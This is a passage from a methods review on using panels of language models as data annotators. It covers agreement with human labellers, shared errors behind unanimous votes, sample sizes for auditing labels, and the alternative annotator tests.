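### Clear items and contested ones

Models come closest to people on items where people agree with each other. For *ReviewMap*, Na and Kim (2026) had five people and two panels of three models each sort 470 comments from peer reviews of scientific papers. One panel consisted of models with downloadable weights (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Super), and the other of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Some comments assess whether a paper supports its claims or meets the standards of its field. Others, which Na and Kim call calibrations,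 judge how much the work matters.

All five people gave the same label to 352 comments, and the panels matched it on 96.6% and 97.2% of them. On the other 118, the panels matched the most common human label 70.3% and 74.6% of the time, about as often as we estimate a typical annotator did. That estimate, about 73%, is based on the overall rate of agreement among the five people, and it counts the annotator's own vote in determining the most common label.

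The two model panels agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.836) than with the most common human label (0.633 and 0.686). Part of that difference is expected, since voting removes some of the noise in both panels. But both panels also labeled more comments as calibrations than the people did, 75 each compared with 51.

Agreement depends on the kind of label as well as the item. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on their election posts separately for each category, using six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column compares the votes of three models with the majority vote of three crowd workers on 1,000 posts.

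| Kappa | Two crowd workers | Two models | Model vote and crowd majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Sensationalism | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

(For sensationalism, the mean printed in the paper lies outside its own range, so the table gives the range.)

The categories come in nearly the same order in every column, so the ones that confuse people also confuse models. But the models' agreement with each other falls much less from conspiracy to satire than their agreement with the crowd does. Someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that satire is reasonably well defined, even though the crowd workers barely agreed on it. The low figures for satire partly reflect its rarity. Workers gave the same answer on 92% of posts, mostly because they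 agreed that a post was not satire.

### How many people 32 models are worth

When careful readers disagree about an item, a researcher may want the panel's votes to split in the same proportions. Li and colleagues measured how well 32 models do this, using ChaosNLI's 100 human labels per item. They report the result as an *error-matched size*, the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would come equally close to those proportions.

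Take an item on which 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third. If all 32 models choose the first label, the panel's shares are 1, 0 and 0, and their squared distance from the human shares is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.26

One person picked at random also gives a single label. Averaged over the people one might pick, the squared distance is

1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

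For the combined labels of m people, the distance is 0.54 / m, so it shrinks as more people answer. The unanimous panel's distance is 0.26, about the same as that of 0.54 / 0.26 ≈ 2.1 people. Three unanimous models would get the same result as three thousand, because the number of models doesn't enter into the calculation.

| How the 32 models vote | Squared distance | Error-matched size |
|---|---|---|
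| 32, 0, 0 | 0.26 | 2.1 people |
| 24, 6, 2 | 0.037 | 14.8 people |
| 0, 32, 0 | 0.86 | 0.6 people |

For a whole dataset, Li and colleagues average each of the two distances over all items before dividing. The 32 models were worth 2.30 people on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.44 on AlphaNLI. On online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models was worth only 1.49 people.

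The sizes are this small because the models tend to choose the same label. Each model gave one answer at temperature zero, so a model that assigned 60% probability to one label and 40% to another could report only the first. When models err in the same direction relative to the human shares, averaging their answers does not remove the error. The direction varies from item to item, so shifting the panel's shares by the same amount on every item would remove only 11% of the squared error on MNLI, 5% on SNLI and almost none on AlphaNLI.

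Adding more models like the existing ones would barely help. Even a panel of unlimited size would be equivalent to only 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 people on the three tasks. Choosing models that differ from one another works better, as the search for diverse panels showed.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models. The human shares come from people who each gave their own reading, while a model may in effect predict the most common reading. People who all tried to guess the most popular answer would also tend to choose the same label. A size of 2.30 also doesn't mean that the panel's majority label is as unreliable as that of two people. In the worked example, the unanimous panel picks the most popular label but is equivalent to only 2.1 people, because it leaves out the other 40%.

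### Variety is not the same as closeness

Li and colleagues chose their diverse panels by how much the models differ in their departures from people. They measure this by calculating the similarity between each pair of models' departures across all items, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). On the item with human shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that chooses the second label departs by −0.6, 0.7 and −0.1, and one that chooses the third departs by −0.6, −0.3 and 0.9. The similarity between these two departures is only 0.06 on this item, although both answers would count as the same error against a gold label.

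If s is the average squared similarity over all pairs, the variety of k models is

k / (1 + (k − 1)s)

The formula for variety is the Kish formula with s in place of phi. On MNLI, s is 0.212, so the variety is about 4.2. The *spectral size* is the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would have the same variety.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes (Kish, errors against the gold label) | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
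| Error-matched size | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Spectral size | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The spectral size is between 1.7 and 1.9 times the error-matched size in every column. The spectral size doesn't account for how far each model departs from people or whether those departures cancel out in the average, so a panel can be quite varied by this measure and still be far from people. When Li and colleagues added a fifth model to panels of four on MNLI, about 4% of the additions clearly improved one measure and worsened the other in both halves of the data.

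Someone who wants to estimate how opinion divides should therefore use the error-matched size. The spectral size is useful for finding models that duplicate each other. Both sizes depend on the task as well as the panel, and they differ so much between tasks that quoting one number for all of them would be risky.

### What a narrow spread reveals about human opinion

When models mostly agree, that is a reasonable sign that careful people would mostly agree too. On the political science tasks, the specialists, the coders and the models all disagreed far more on the same kinds of text. A narrow spread of labels among models can be closer to informed opinion than a wide spread among people. On the texts where the models agreed most, two specialists gave the same label 93% of the time, but two crowd workers did so only 60% of the time. Much of the crowd workers' disagreement on those texts probably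 came from inattention or confusion about the codebook rather than a difference of opinion.

But a narrow spread of model votes doesn't show how large the human minority is. Readers split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety". If every model chose "neutral", the panel's squared distance from the human shares would be 0.5, the same as for one randomly chosen reader. The panel's votes would omit the answer that half of the readers chose, and they would look the same as votes on an item on which all readers agree.

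The votes also don't identify who is in the minority. In the election study, the 34 crowd workers' political ideology was associated with how they labelled the posts, most strongly for speculation. Workers further to the right were somewhat more likely to see hate speech and slightly less likely to see speculation. Only six of the 34 called themselves conservative or very conservative, so these patterns may reflect a few individuals' habits. They still show that even the human majority can depend on who was asked. A researcher who wants to know how a particular group reads a post has to ask members of that group.

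## What unanimity and disagreement say about a single item

Real panels are much less reliable than they would be if their models erred independently. This matters because many teams trust an 11–0 vote more than a 6–5 vote, so they accept unanimous labels and have people check only the split ones. Suppose nine models err independently and are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Each vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by four, so a 5–4 majority is right 80% of the time, a 6–3 majority is right 98% of the time, and a 9–0 vote is wrong about once in 262,000 cases. But when Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on MNLI items, 9.1% of their labels were wrong.

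### How well the vote split tracks accuracy

Whether a panel is unanimous still helps predict whether its label matches the human one. In Na and Kim's study of peer-review comments, the three open-weight models matched the most common human label on 95.8% of the comments where they were unanimous and 56.5% of the rest. They matched it on 90.0% of all 470 comments, so they must have been unanimous on about 401. A person who reviewed only the other 69 would have found 30 of the panel's 47 mismatches with the human label and missed 17.

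*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger relationship between agreement and accuracy. A panel at Amazon judged whether a product's description supports a stated attribute, such as the colour silver. Seven models were each run with three prompts, for a total of 21 votes per product on 12,726 products. The winning label was correct 65.1% of the time when it had less than half the votes, 98.8% when it had more than 85%, and 100% when the vote was unanimous.

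That 100% partly reflects how the researchers scored the votes. Each product already had a label from the process that generated the data, and the researchers counted any vote that matched it as correct without review. An expert later checked a sample of these matches and overturned none of 100 unanimous votes and 12 of 300 mixed ones. But finding no errors in 100 items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

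A split vote doesn't show that the majority is wrong, and people may not be able to settle the item either. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree more on texts that also divide human coders. For *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a dataset on whether company filings follow accounting standards, analysts labelled the items on which three models disagreed. All three analysts labelled 161 of these items, including nearly all those on which the models gave three different answers, and were unanimous on only 81.

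*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement among models as weak evidence that an answer is correct and disagreement as strong evidence that it should be checked. But agreement is stronger evidence when the models share errors less often, so it isn't always weak.

### Why shared errors stay in the unanimous group

Suppose that all the models in a panel are wrong together on a share c of yes-or-no items, and that on the rest each model errs independently with probability e. By Bayes' rule, the error rate among items on which all k models agree is

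P(wrong | unanimous) = (c + (1 − c)eᵏ) / (c + (1 − c)(eᵏ + (1 − e)ᵏ))

The numerator is the share of all items on which the panel is unanimous and wrong, and the denominator is the share on which it is unanimous. The table applies the formula to 10,000 items, with c = 2% and e = 10%.

| Models | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong, scattered errors | Unanimous and wrong, shared errors | Error rate among unanimous items |
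|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,820 | 980 | 200 | 11.8% |
| 3 | 7,144 | 10 | 200 | 2.9% |
| 9 | 3,797 | 0 | 200 | 5.0% |
| 25 | 704 | 0 | 200 | 22.1% |

Three models are enough to remove nearly all the scattered errors from the unanimous group. Each extra model then removes mostly right answers, because it gets some items wrong that the others got right. The 200 shared errors remain, so the error rate among unanimous items rises again.

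Real panels shouldn't deteriorate this much, since many items are so easy that almost every model gets them right. Even so, with a large panel it makes sense to accept near-unanimous votes, so that more of the correct answers are kept.

### Agreement among models that solve a problem separately

The most favourable evidence for agreement comes from reasoning problems with checkable answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026; not the Liu of Liu and Hou) used agreement to choose among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B had written for each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solved the same problem without seeing those solutions, and the method picked the solution whose final answer matched most of theirs. Liu compared this method with four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions.

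| Percentage of problems solved | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of Qwen's 12 answers | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Best trained verifier on that benchmark | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 32.3 |
| Agreement with the other models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Best possible choice among the 12 | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

Agreement did at least as well as the best verifier on all four benchmarks and needed no training. The margins were small, though. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, and the leads on MATH-500 and GPQA (graduate-level science) were not statistically significant.

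The comparison also favours the panel because the verifiers could only score Qwen's solutions, whereas the panel included three more large models that solved the problem themselves. On AIME 2024, a vote of all four models' own answers was right 70.0% of the time, nearly twice as often as Qwen's most common answer. To separate agreement from ability, Liu compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from one model, at the same average accuracy. Votes among different models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference was only −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

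Liu also proposes a law that predicts how often all k models will agree on the same wrong answer. It uses their average accuracy a, the average correlation ρ between their errors, and the share s of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong answer. With t = 1/ρ − 1,

unanimous and wrong = sᵏ × (1 − a)t / t × ((1 − a)t + 1) / (t + 1) × … × ((1 − a)t + k − 1) / (t + k − 1)

Each fraction is the probability that the next model is wrong, given that all the previous ones were. For four models with a = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the fractions are 0.10, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.775, so all four are wrong on 3.0% of problems. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.01%. The factor sᵏ is the probability that, when all the models are wrong, they all choose the popular wrong answer. With s = 0.8 it is 0.41, so all four give that answer on 1.2% of problems.

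A more detailed version of the law, which uses the shares of up to six popular wrong answers, predicted this rate to within 0.9 percentage points on average across seven benchmarks. The simpler version above predicted 41% for MMLU-Pro, where the true rate was 14%. Liu calls the law parameter-free because nothing is fitted to the outcome it predicts, but measuring its inputs takes a few hundred labelled problems, and a team with those labels could count the unanimous errors directly.

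The law is more useful for predicting what a larger panel would do, but its assumptions are optimistic for that purpose. It implies that unanimous errors disappear as models are added, so it can't account for errors that every model makes because the codebook is faulty.

On MATH-500, the four models were unanimous on 425 of 500 problems, and only two of those answers differed from the key. On GPQA, they were unanimous on 26 of 198, and six of those answers differed from the key. For someone deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer, the relevant error rate on GPQA is 6 in 26, or 23%. Liu reports the six as 3% of all problems.

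Liu inspected all six. Two were grading faults, such as rejecting "1, 2, and 4" because the key had "1, 2, 4". In the third, the models gave an enthalpy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram, which is arguably not a chemistry error. In the fourth, the models all linked an absorption line to its most familiar source. In the fifth, they all made the same assumption about a particle accelerator, and in the sixth, they all left out the same details of a molecule's structure. Liu attributes the four cases that weren't grading faults to conventions or rules of thumb that the models share.

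Grading faults may have affected many more problems than these. The four-model vote scored only 36.9% on GPQA and 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, where the models in Kim's pool ranged from 40% to 92%. If the software rejected many correct answers, the 30% of unanimous MMLU-Pro answers that differed from the key overstate how often the panel was wrong.

### Eight votes from one model

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports high error rates among unanimous answers to medical questions. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who labelled election posts.) In its main experiment, the eight votes on each question all came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, answering repeatedly with some randomness.

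| Benchmark | All eight answers agree | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

Repeated answers from one model are a weaker test of an answer than a vote among different models. Random sampling varies the wording and some of the reasoning, but a misconception the model learned in training will usually appear every time. In Liu's experiments, errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and at 0.47 between models from different families.

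Other studies also found that a model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. Ding drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, and when at least 80% of them agreed on a GPQA question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three further answers from the same model agreed with the original wrong answer for four of a DeepSeek model's nine errors and two of a Claude Sonnet model's eight.

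The medical error rates are therefore weak evidence about panels of different models. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models of the same size, but never combined the models' votes. With HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which is trained for medical reasoning, only 6.2% of unanimous MedQA answers were wrong. But the experiment shows that the error rate among unanimous answers can rise steeply with difficulty, so a team can't measure it on one dataset and assume it holds for another.

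### Probing an agreement

One way to test a unanimous answer is to search for evidence against it and then ask the model again. Wang and colleagues had the model write the search queries, retrieved up to eight documents, and asked for eight new answers with the documents in view. The prompt asked the model to re-examine its answer but change it only if the evidence warranted this. They counted an answer as overturned if it lost its majority.

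Across the three main benchmarks, the challenge overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. The retrieved evidence caused these reversals. On MedQA, the request to re-examine the answer overturned nothing by itself, and unrelated documents overturned only 1.0% of wrong answers.

Challenging unanimous answers brings little practical gain because most of them are right. Of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA, 100 were wrong. The challenge overturned 14 of those and about 27 right ones, so most of the answers it overturned had been right. Among the 705 answers that survived, 86 were wrong, or 12.2%, compared with 13.4% before. Wang and colleagues achieved a lower error rate by also measuring whether the eight explanations supported one another. With a threshold set on labelled questions, their system answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of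 9.0%.

For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options is a probe that takes less work. Ding did this twice for 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer throughout on only 35% of them and GPT-4.1 on 56%, so some of their apparent confidence depended on an option's letter rather than its content.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, combine several such signals into a risk score for each panel verdict. Their judges choose the better of two answers, and the method uses the probability that each judge gives to its choice. Where possible, the judges also see the two answers in reverse order or apply stricter criteria. A statistical model then produces three signals:

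- u, how close the panel's overall preference is to an even split
- d, how uncertain each judge is and how far its probability departs from what the other judges' responses predict
- p, how much the probabilities move when the order or the criteria change

The method converts each signal to a percentile between 0 and 1 by comparing it with unlabelled items, and combines them as

risk = 1 − ((1 − u)(1 − d)(1 − p))^(1/3)

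One very high percentile is enough to raise the risk score. In one example, every judge preferred answer A but the human label was B. The first two percentiles were unremarkable (0.65 and 0.48), but the verdict was among the most sensitive to changes in the prompt, so its risk score was 0.967.

The risk score can separate items with identical votes. When a wrong and a right verdict had the same votes from the same judges, it rated the wrong one as riskier 69% of the time on average. On the Chatbot Arena data, the majority vote differed from the human preference on 34.3% of items. Among the half with the lowest risk scores, it differed on 19.5%, compared with 25.2% for the half with the most lopsided votes. Averaging the judges' probabilities gave 22.9%, so this much simpler method captured a good part of the gain.

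The method requires access to the judges' probabilities, which not every provider offers. More importantly, its statistical model is based on the panel's own consensus, so the risk score will be low if all the judges make the same error under every order and rubric. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a probe that can prove an error without labels. Each model receives a claim and its opposite in separate requests, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they both accepted a false one. A labelling team could do the same by asking whether a post breaks a rule and, in a separate request, whether it complies. The probe exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset, when it used written answers and corrected for the models' tendency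 to say yes. It misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### How many unanimous items to check

A stable shared error can pass all these probes, so people have to check some unanimous items too. A reasonable rule is to give them every item with a split vote and a random sample of the unanimous ones, mixed together and without the models' labels. If a large panel splits on too many items, the team can set a threshold, such as 90% agreement, and sample at random from the items above it. When a dataset already has labels, people should also review items where the unanimous vote contradicts the existing label, like the 134 that Degtiarev and colleagues found in MMStar.

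*When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public comments on policy, adds a step in which each model receives the others' labels and may revise its own. People then concentrate on the comments where the models still disagree. This saves work, but agreement reached only after this step is not independent, so it is safer to treat those items as split.

The size of the random sample depends on the error rate the team wants to rule out. If a share r of the unanimous items is wrong, the probability of finding no errors in n random items is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

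r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 300 items, the bound is 0.99%. If the check does find errors, the same bound takes a larger sample.

| Error rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Items to check if none is wrong | If one is wrong | If two are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |

The team should fix the sample size in advance, because extending the sample until the result looks good makes the bound too optimistic. The size of the dataset hardly affects the bound unless the dataset is small, but it determines how many wrong labels a given error rate implies. Among 80,000 unanimous items, an error rate of 1% would mean 800 wrong labels.

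When one label is rare, the team should sample the unanimous items separately for each label. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and the panel unanimously labels 9,000 posts "not hateful". If 1% of those labels are wrong, the panel has missed 90 of the 500 hateful posts, or 18%. To show that it missed no more than 10, people would have to check about 2,700 of the 9,000 and find no errors. In company filings, all four of Gun's systems missed the same covenant limits, so those errors were also hidden among unanimous "no" labels.

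The team should trace any error in the random sample to its cause, as Gun did. If the cause is a missing definition or a faulty rule, the team can correct it and run the panel again. The team then needs a new random sample to measure the error rate, because it based the correction on errors in the old one.

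## Testing a panel against human annotators

Before a team gives 100,000 posts to a panel, it can have people label a few hundred of them and check whether the panel does about as well as a person. Agreement among the models is only weak evidence that it does, because models share errors. The test result depends on which people the team asks, how much worse than a person it allows the panel to be, and whether the test's design accidentally favours the panel.

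### Choosing the human reference

The same model can look useful or useless depending on who supplies the human labels. The SummEval dataset contains 1,600 news summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B rate the same summaries and correlated its ratings with each group's average.

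| Correlation between ratings | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Model and crowd workers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowd worker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

A stronger model would probably not have matched the crowd workers any better. Across six versions of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.05. The experts could not predict the crowd workers' ratings either.

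The crowd workers agreed with each other, so they were not answering at random. Narayanan estimates each group's reliability, the expected correlation between its average ratings and those of a second group of the same kind and size. It was about 0.83 for the crowd workers and between 0.71 and 0.96 for the experts, depending on the quality being rated. A researcher who checked only reliability would have accepted both groups.

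The cause of the difference is unclear. The two groups followed different procedures and had different training. The experts rated everything twice and could see each other's scores the second time, which raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd workers' agreement is also odd. They agreed mostly about individual summaries, not whole articles or systems, yet neither the experts' scores nor the model's reflect whatever the crowd workers were responding to. The result would look much the same if the published data attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of each article. There is no direct evidence of this error, but Narayanan's main check on the data, reproducing published agreement figures, would not have detected it.

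A team should choose the human reference according to what the labels are for. If the purpose is to compare summarisation systems, the crowd's ratings are useless, because the choice of system explains only about 1% of their variance, which is what chance would produce. It explains 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, so those ratings contain information about the systems, though this doesn't prove the experts right. The right people are trained moderators for a content policy and readers for a study of how readers react to a post.

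### The alternative annotator test

After choosing its annotators, a team needs a rule for deciding whether the panel is close enough to them. A fixed threshold such as 90% agreement doesn't work, because on some tasks careful people don't agree that often. The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, uses the annotators' own agreement as the standard (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*). It has six steps and is designed for at least three people who have labelled the same items.

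1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, score the model and that person by how well each matches the remaining annotators. For categories, the score is the share of the others who gave the same label.

2. Calculate the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person scores at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.

3. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's share, because a model is cheaper and may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. The suggested margins are 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.10 for crowd workers.

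4. Test whether the model's share is larger than the person's reduced share by more than chance would explain. For each item, let d be 1 if the person matches the others better, −1 if the model does, and 0 for a tie. With n items, an average d̄ and a standard deviation s, the test statistic is

   t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

   A large negative value favours the model.

5. Repeat this for every annotator, then correct for having run several tests, since each one is another chance of a lucky win. With m annotators, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one in position i with

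   (i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

   Find the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold. The model wins that comparison and all those with smaller p-values.

6. Divide the number of wins by the number of annotators to get the winning rate. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

### An example with three annotators

Suppose three trained annotators, A, B and C, have each labeled 100 posts as hateful or not. A team wants to know whether a panel's majority vote could replace one of them, and sets the margin at 0.15.

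| | Posts | Panel sides with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All three people agree | 74 | 63 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 13 | 10 |
| B disagrees with A and C | 8 | 5 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 5 | 2 |

The test first leaves out A and compares both A's answers and the panel's with those of B and C. On 11 posts, all three people agree and the panel differs, so A does better. On 10 posts, the panel agrees with B and C but A differs, so the panel does better. The other 79 posts are ties. These include every post on which B and C disagree, because any yes-or-no answer then matches exactly one of them.

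The panel therefore does at least as well as A on 89 posts, and A does at least as well as the panel on 90. A's lead is 0.01, or −0.14 after subtracting the margin. This gives t = −3.04 and p = 0.0015.

| Annotator left out | Panel better | Person better | Person's lead minus margin | p-value | Threshold | Panel wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | −0.14 | 0.0015 | 0.009 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 11 | −0.09 | 0.013 | 0.018 | Yes |
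| C | 2 | 11 | −0.06 | 0.045 | 0.027 | No |

With the correction, the panel has a winning rate of 2/3 and passes. Without the correction, it would also have beaten C, since 0.045 is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The panel did worse than all three people and passes only because of the margin. With a margin of 0.10, it would have beaten none of them. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin in their experiments, almost every model passed with margins above 0.3 and almost none did with margins below 0.05. A team should therefore choose the margin before seeing any results and explain the choice. The suggested margins are largest for experts because experts cost the most, but experts often label things like medical images, where mistakes do the most harm, so a smaller margin may make more sense there.

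A panel can fail the test simply because the sample was too small. Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough with a margin of 0.20, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.10. Careless annotators also make the test easier to pass, so a result means little without a report of how well the annotators agreed with each other.

If only one expert is available, a variant of the test compares the model with non-experts by how often each matches the expert. This shows whether the model or the non-experts should annotate the remaining items, but it doesn't show that the model is as good as another expert would be.

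### When different people label different items

The alt-test compares the model with individual annotators, so each annotator has to label a reasonable number of items that the others also label. Many datasets don't meet this condition. On crowdsourcing sites a worker may label five items and leave, and some published datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a version in *ALTRA-TEST* that requires only that each item have at least three human labels, from any annotators.

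The AltRA-Test measures what happens to agreement when a model's label replaces one of the human labels. It draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. It then makes a second copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both copies. With the default margin, the quantity of interest is

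(alpha with the model − alpha of people only) + 0.1 × (1 − alpha of people only)

The last term lets disagreement grow by up to 10%. The test repeats the whole draw several hundred times, and the model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the draws.

In simulations with four labels and 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the human annotators and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better models. Yes-or-no questions need more items, because the test accepted only 82% of the better models even with 200.

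The margin is a problem when people barely agree. Suppose the replacement label is random, with the same label frequencies as the human ones. Both labels then come from people in only one of the three pairs, so alpha falls to about a third of its original value.

| Alpha of people only | Loss the test allows | Approximate loss from a random label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.13 |
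| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.03 |

In the last row, a model that ignores the text loses less agreement than the test allows. In the simulations, random labels passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05, but never when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Below that level, a team should first find out whether the codebook is vague, the annotators are careless or the question divides people.

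On real data, the result depended mostly on the task. Omar and colleagues ran 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. All eleven text models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on the Loneliness dataset. Human annotators had an alpha of 0.90 on that dataset, so strong human agreement doesn't mean a task is easy for models.

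A model can also pass against annotators as a whole but fail against particular groups of them. One dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, records the annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the test drew labels from everyone, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of the 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. If the labels are supposed to represent several groups, the team should test each group separately, which requires at least three labels per item from every group.

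Neither test can detect errors that the models share with the annotators. If the annotators all misread the codebook in the same way, a panel that makes the same error will pass both tests.

### Testing a panel's vote

Both tests work for anything that gives one label per item, so they can test a panel's majority vote in place of the single model. The team should first settle the panel's members, their prompts, any weights and the rule for ties, then test the label the full procedure produces rather than each member separately.

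The team should also test the best single model. Calderon and colleagues treated a majority vote over four models (two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5) and several prompts as one annotator on five datasets. The vote had a higher average winning rate than the best single model and prompt on only one dataset. On SummEval its winning rate was 0.02, while GPT-4o mini with four solved examples reached 0.77. The comparison favours the single models somewhat, because it uses the best of twelve combinations of model and prompt, chosen after the fact, but it gives no reason to assume that a vote will pass the test more easily.

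Passing either test shows only that the panel's vote could replace one annotator. Many teams want it to replace the majority vote of three or five people, which is a higher standard because a panel can match single annotators and still do much worse than their majority.

To test for this, a team needs more human labels per item. With six, it can split the annotators into two groups of three and check whether the first group's majority or the panel's vote better matches the second group. It can then repeat the comparison with different splits. Fifty items labelled by six people may be more useful for this test than 100 items labelled by three.

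### Mistakes that favour the panel

If a team chooses a prompt using the same items it later tests the panel on, the panel will look better than it is. For example, if a team tries 20 prompts on 100 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80% with independent errors, the best one will score about 87% by luck. Similar prompts make many of the same errors, so the real effect is usually smaller, but not zero. The proof that the AltRA-Test rarely accepts a bad model assumes that the team chose the model and prompt without looking at the test items. When Omar and colleagues counted a model as passing if any of up to five prompts passed, the number of passes rose from 71 to 95, and some of the extra 24 were probably luck.

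A panel can agree with human annotators overall and still fail on rare labels. On 89% of SummEval summaries, the most common expert rating for consistency was 5, so a rater that always answered 5 would pass the alt-test. Mistral 7B nearly always answered 5 and passed, although its ratings across the dataset correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the inverse of its label's frequency. With 90 acceptable posts and 10 hateful ones, each hateful post would count nine times as much as an acceptable one.

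Weighting can't make up for having too few hateful posts in the sample. If 5% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 100 contains about five of them. Even if the panel finds all five, its true recall could be as low as 55%. To get 60 hateful posts, the team would need about 1,200 random ones. The team can label fewer posts by adding some that at least one model called hateful, as long as it records how it chose them and weights the results accordingly. It still has to include some posts that every model called acceptable.

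Easy test items also raise the score. Some teams drop the items on which their annotators disagreed, because these have no clear answer. In the study of peer-review comments, this would have raised the open-weight panel's agreement with people from 90.0% to 96.6%. Real data contain difficult items, so the test should include them and report a separate result for the items on which annotators disagreed.

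A good result on one task may not apply even to a closely related one. In one of the alt-test experiments, models rated photographs of skin lesions on five features. All of them passed on the colour features, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A single test on the combined ratings would have hidden this difference. A team with five kinds of text and three annotators for each should run the alt-test separately on each kind, and include all 15 p-values in one correction.

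A new model version also needs a new test, even if it is supposed to be better. In the SummEval experiment, scores from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 correlated less with the experts' scores than those from the 1.5-billion version (0.32 on average, compared with 0.41). Narayanan attributes the drop to sensitivity to the prompt. The team can reuse its human labels for the new version, since they don't depend on the model. But if it tries many versions on the same items and keeps the best, it is again using the test data to make the choice.

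### Showing annotators the model's answer

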